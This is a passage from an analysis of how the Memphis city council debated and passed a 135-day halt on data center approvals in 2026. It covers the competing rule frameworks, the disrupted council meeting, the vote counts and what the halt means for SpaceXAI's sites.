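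The comparison is more encouraging for a pause on future projects, the ordinance's main proposal. A general halt on new applications would interfere less with any one owner than Nashville's actions did, since Memphis was not trying to take anyone's land. If the zoning board's view survives an appeal and other cities follow it, a pause could also stop projects whose developers have applied but don't yet have a permit. If Hargis was right, it could stop only projects whose developers haven't applied. White's question was a good reason to draft the ordinance carefully, but the Nashville case so far doesn't show that a moratorium is too risky to try.

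The pause could also have prompted the state to step in. Shortly before the Memphis vote, State Senator Heidi Campbell announced plans for a bill guaranteeing local governments the authority to approve or reject data centers. The Flyer reported concerns that the General Assembly might restrict local regulation instead. Such a law could have undone a year's work on new rules, even if no one sued.

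## From the August proposal to the October votes

The pause passed its second reading on September 1, but by then some council members doubted that Memphis needed it and had begun to push back, Hardiman reported that evening. Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren had proposed rules for data centers as a middle ground, and other members tried to use council procedure to delay those proposals.

### Spinosa's framework and Warren's

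Spinosa presented a five-part framework to the council's planning and zoning committee. According to the Memphis Flyer, it covered compliance with environmental standards, protection of electricity customers from infrastructure costs, water security, protection of residents, and local business and jobs. He compared the growth of data centers to the space race and said the city didn't have to either turn companies away or accept their terms. Word In Black quoted him as saying that Memphis had not used its "leverage to benefit the entire community".

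The framework was more a list of subjects than a set of rules, and Spinosa called it a first step. Parts of it would have had little effect on SpaceXAI. Memphis environmental standards can't apply to the turbines in Mississippi, which cause many of the complaints about Colossus 2. Protecting electricity customers matters less while the company generates most of its own power. It would matter more if the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) agreed to the larger supply the company requested in August, because someone would have to pay for any new lines and substations.

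Warren's more specific plan would ban data centers that evaporate large amounts of water for cooling or withdraw large amounts locally. Evaporative cooling needs a constant new supply of water because the water carries heat away as vapor, whereas a closed loop reuses the same water. A ban could make a real difference at a site like Colossus 1, where the city utility, MLGW, expected demand of a million gallons a day. It would probably change less on Tulane Road, where chillers and fans release heat into the air.

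Warren also wanted public disclosure, penalties and enforcement for future expansions. Disclosure is the measure in the two plans that comes closest to addressing JB Smiley's complaint about Minihard. If xAI had had to state its expected water and power use before building, it could hardly have kept the building's purpose secret. Warren said that people mainly objected to data centers whose use of local resources they couldn't control, and that he didn't want Memphis to become a "data center desert".

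### Why rules would have ended the pause

Allan Wade, the council's attorney, told the committee that the pause would give the city time to develop a framework like Spinosa's. He said the framework could be ready in less than a year and that the city would then no longer need the pause. "You can't continue a moratorium indefinitely," he said.

His reasoning follows from the sponsors' own argument that the city should stop approving data centers because it had no rules for judging them. Once it has rules, staff can check each application against them and reject those that don't comply. If the city still refused every application, the pause would in effect be a ban, which would be harder to defend in court. Jana Swearengen-Washington, the council chair and one of the sponsors, had said she wasn't proposing a ban.

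But Wade's point also meant that members who disliked the pause could end it early by quickly passing rules, even weak ones. Word In Black described this as giving activists their pause while creating a way to end it. That worry is reasonable because the framework has so little detail, but it isn't evidence that Spinosa intended this.

The framework also could not replace the pause in the meantime, because it would not have stopped anyone from applying under the old rules while the council debated it.

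### What the critics wanted instead

Amber Sherman, a community organizer, called the committee meeting a "mess". She told the full council that residents had clearly requested a moratorium and that Spinosa had answered with a framework they "didn't ask for". She asked why council members, especially the white ones, so often disregarded what the community wanted, and accused the council of trying to please businesses and donors. Spinosa represents a predominantly white district.

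Yolanda Cooper-Sutton objected that the proposed rules failed to address the placement of data centers in Black communities, where SpaceXAI has built all of its Memphis data centers. She had been working on her own framework with Shelby County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon, but said the council had told her she couldn't move forward with it.

Cooper-Sutton's criticism is harder to answer than Sherman's because better rules of the kind Spinosa proposed wouldn't address it. A data center could meet every emissions and water standard and still stand next to the same neighborhoods. Companies can build on industrial land without a council vote, so they will keep choosing it, and much of that land is near Black communities that already live with other industry. The council could change this through zoning, for example by requiring a minimum distance from homes. Spinosa replied that everyone in the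 city should benefit from data center development, but this concerns who gets the money and doesn't address her question about who has to live beside the buildings.

Sarah Houston, who runs Protect Our Aquifer, praised the council for advancing the pause, which she said would allow time to "get these guardrails right". She wanted rules on water and turbines, a ban on nondisclosure agreements for city officials, and a joint ordinance for the city and Shelby County.

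The ban on nondisclosure agreements would have mattered in 2024, when MLGW officials signed them before the announcement of Colossus 1. It might not have helped with Minihard, since there is no evidence that an agreement kept anyone from telling the council about it. A joint ordinance would stop a developer from avoiding Memphis's rules by building elsewhere in the county, though SpaceXAI could still avoid them by building in Mississippi, as it already had.

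### The meeting of October 6

At the pace of the first two readings, the council would have held the final vote on September 15. On October 6, members postponed it again, this time by two weeks, in front of an audience that had come to see them vote.

More than 100 people had packed the meeting, according to TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026). They began to chant when they learned of the delay. Cooper-Sutton reportedly argued with protesters, telling them "I ain't no coward", and then accused Smiley of repeatedly confusing people. Smiley reportedly said that the council should have listened to the people who came before it decided what was best for them.

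Two women pulled hair, slapped and punched each other in the lobby while protesters inside the council chamber kept chanting. The Daily Memphian's *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed* reported that police and City Hall security cleared the chamber. The pause was the first of more than 30 agenda items, and the rest of the meeting didn't take place.

It isn't clear why the council delayed the vote, or what Cooper-Sutton thought Smiley had confused people about. The two argued even though both had supported the pause, so the council's divisions weren't only about whether members wanted data centers.

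The postponements also gave developers five more weeks to apply under the existing rules, though there is no public sign that SpaceXAI did so.

### The votes of October 20

Another large crowd came to the council chambers on October 20 to support the longer pause. Johnathan Isom, a co-founder of the community service group Young Minds United, told the council that the aim was "not to stop progress" but to give the city time to study the risks and put protections in place. The longer pause failed on a 6–6 tie. The council then voted 7–5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days, the West Kentucky Star reported.

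The first reading in August passed 13–0, so if the council's membership hadn't changed since, all six members who voted no had previously voted yes. Some may have thought the pause would drive investment away or expose the city to a lawsuit, the two main arguments against it that summer. Others may have supported a pause all along but wanted a shorter one.

Each total accounts for only 12 of the 13 members. One more yes would have passed the longer pause, and one vote moving from yes to no would have defeated the 135-day halt. At least one member who hadn't voted for the longer pause must have voted for the shorter one. More may have done so if some supporters of the longer pause rejected 135 days as too short.

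The West Kentucky Star reported the totals but not how each member voted. The three sponsors, Smiley, Swearengen-Washington and Green, were the most likely to have voted for the longer pause. Spinosa had offered an alternative, so he probably voted against it. Warren's vote is harder to infer because he had also offered an alternative but wanted stricter controls on water.

Rhonda Logan, whose comments that day are the best known of any member's, said that land use was "the only thing that we can do" and that Musk had been able to come to Memphis only because the land was zoned industrial. She was right about the most important fact, since industrial zoning is why neither Colossus 1 nor Minihard needed a council vote. But she slightly understated the council's powers. It had also voted on selling city land to the company and on spending the taxes it paid, and could have asked for something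 in return either time. Her argument could support voting for a short halt to change the zoning or voting against any halt that didn't change it.

### How long the failed pause would have lasted

News organizations reported three different lengths for the failed moratorium. On the morning of the vote, CNN's *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026) described a proposed development pause of up to a year. That night, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) gave the length as 18 months. About half an hour later, CBS News reported it as one year. The Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* called the moratorium "indefinite".

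Later reports still disagreed on the length of the proposed moratorium. A West Kentucky Star article by a reporter for the news service The Center Square gave 18 months on October 22. Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) went back to one year on November 2.

The council or the sponsors most likely lengthened the one-year ordinance to 18 months shortly before the final vote. The best evidence is that CNN reported "up to a year" that morning but 18 months by the evening, a change its reporter would have had a reason to make. The Center Square also reported 18 months. The one-year figure had been in the news since August, so a reporter could easily have carried it over from earlier coverage. But none of these accounts describes an amendment, so this remains an inference.

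The council voted on "a pair" of moratorium proposals, according to The Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers*. The second was almost certainly the 135-day halt, which Johnson (2026), in *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote*, also distinguishes from the ordinance that tied. The pair therefore doesn't explain the discrepancy between one year and 18 months, because if those had been separate proposals, the council would have voted on at least three.

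"Indefinite" is the hardest description to reconcile with the others. It may be loose wording for a pause much longer than 135 days. Or the final text may have ended the pause when the city adopted rules, with a limit of 18 months, so the pause had a maximum length but no fixed end date. That would also match Wade's advice that the pause should end when the city had rules.

### When the 135-day halt began

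The halt lasts until March 4, 2027, if it began on the day of the vote, but it may have begun later. The West Kentucky Star calls the measure an ordinance, and a Memphis ordinance needs three readings. No account mentions an earlier vote on a 135-day measure. If the October 20 vote was only the first reading, and the other two followed at two-week intervals, the halt would have begun on November 17 and would end on April 1.

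The halt was more likely a resolution, which a council can normally pass in a single vote. News reports described it as final, and Johnson called it "legislation" but used "ordinance" only for the measure that tied. If it was a resolution, the March date is probably right, but the halt may be easier to challenge. A developer could argue that because the zoning code is an ordinance, the council needs another ordinance to suspend approvals under it.

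Either way, the halt is about a quarter as long as an 18-month pause. It could delay SpaceXAI's next project in Memphis by its full length, which is about as long as the company needs to put up a building.

### What it means for Minihard and SpaceXAI's other land

The halt almost certainly came too late to stop Minihard. The company had applied for the permit more than seven months before the vote, and the structure was probably complete by early November. The state's vested rights law protects a project that far along, and there is no indication that the council tried to revoke any approvals.

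As with the August proposal, a dispute was still possible over smaller approvals, including the final inspection and certificate of occupancy that cities commonly require before anyone can use a new building. No such dispute has become public.

SpaceXAI probably has room for another data center on its land around Minihard, even after allowing for cooling equipment. A new building would need a new permit, though, and planning staff should not issue one before the halt ends.

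SpaceXAI might still be able to apply during the 135-day pause. The August ordinance would have stopped the city from accepting applications as well as approving them, but the West Kentucky Star describes the 135-day measure only as a halt on approvals. If staff can still accept applications, the company could submit one now and argue in March that the old rules apply to it. That argument depends on whether an application without a permit is enough to create a vested right. Nashville's zoning board decided that question against DC Blox on December 3, though the decision could be appealed.

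The halt also restricts new buildings much more than it restricts adding computers to existing ones. Musk's plan for Macrohard includes 110,000 more processors than SpaceX's prospectus accounted for there, an addition half the size of Minihard. The company may be able to install these processors in a warehouse it already uses without seeking anything the city would consider approval of a new data center. The halt also does not apply in Southaven, where the company was building its two newest sites.

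### Writing the rules

The city has to write its rules before the halt ends if it wants them to apply to the next project. The West Kentucky Star reported that the halt gives the council time to review issues including zoning, but there is no sign that it sets the council a deadline. If the halt expires first, staff will go back to approving data centers on industrial land under the existing code, as in August.

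Drafting had begun by mid-November. The Daily Memphian's *Proposed Memphis data center regulations start to show up in writing* reported that the council had paused "a raft of similar and competing proposals" while members and city planners worked on more specific regulations and land-use requirements. Spinosa's and Warren's plans are presumably among those paused. Combining them makes sense because the city needs one set of rules, but members will have to settle disagreements they could avoid while the plans were separate.

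The council meets about every two weeks, and an ordinance needs three readings. To pass rules by March 2, its first Tuesday meeting that month, it would have to hold the first reading by February 2. That leaves about eight weeks from early December, including the holidays, to draft rules that can go to a vote. The county commission will probably have to agree too, because the rules are meant to go into the Unified Development Code, which covers Shelby County as well as Memphis. The council could extend the halt instead, but with a 7–5 majority, losing one vote would defeat the extension.

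The drafters' most important question is whether a large data center should still count as an ordinary industrial use. If the code required a public hearing or a council vote for each one, SpaceXAI would have to describe its next building before starting work. A limit on noise or water use would not by itself require that, since staff could check compliance without telling the council. It isn't yet clear which approach the drafts take.

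Nashville was further along by this point. Its pause ran only until December 1, not much longer than the Memphis halt, but it had adopted permanent rules at the start, so developers faced new requirements when the pause ended. Memphis is trying to write its rules in about the same amount of time as Nashville's pause lasted.

### The mayor, the county and the state

Mayor Paul Young doesn't appear to have tried to block or lengthen the halt. City planners in his administration are helping to draft the rules, and the planning division has to turn away applications in the meantime. The division also serves Shelby County, so the same staff may have to refuse a data center inside the city limits and process one just outside them. There is no sign that the county commission has passed a matching pause, although Houston requested a joint ordinance and Sugarmon worked with Cooper-Sutton.

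The state legislature normally convenes in January, so it had taken no action on the Memphis halt by early December. Its session will overlap with the last weeks of the halt. The halt may well expire before the session ends, so the council will probably have to write its rules before it knows whether legislators will guarantee local control, as State Senator Heidi Campbell proposes, or restrict it.
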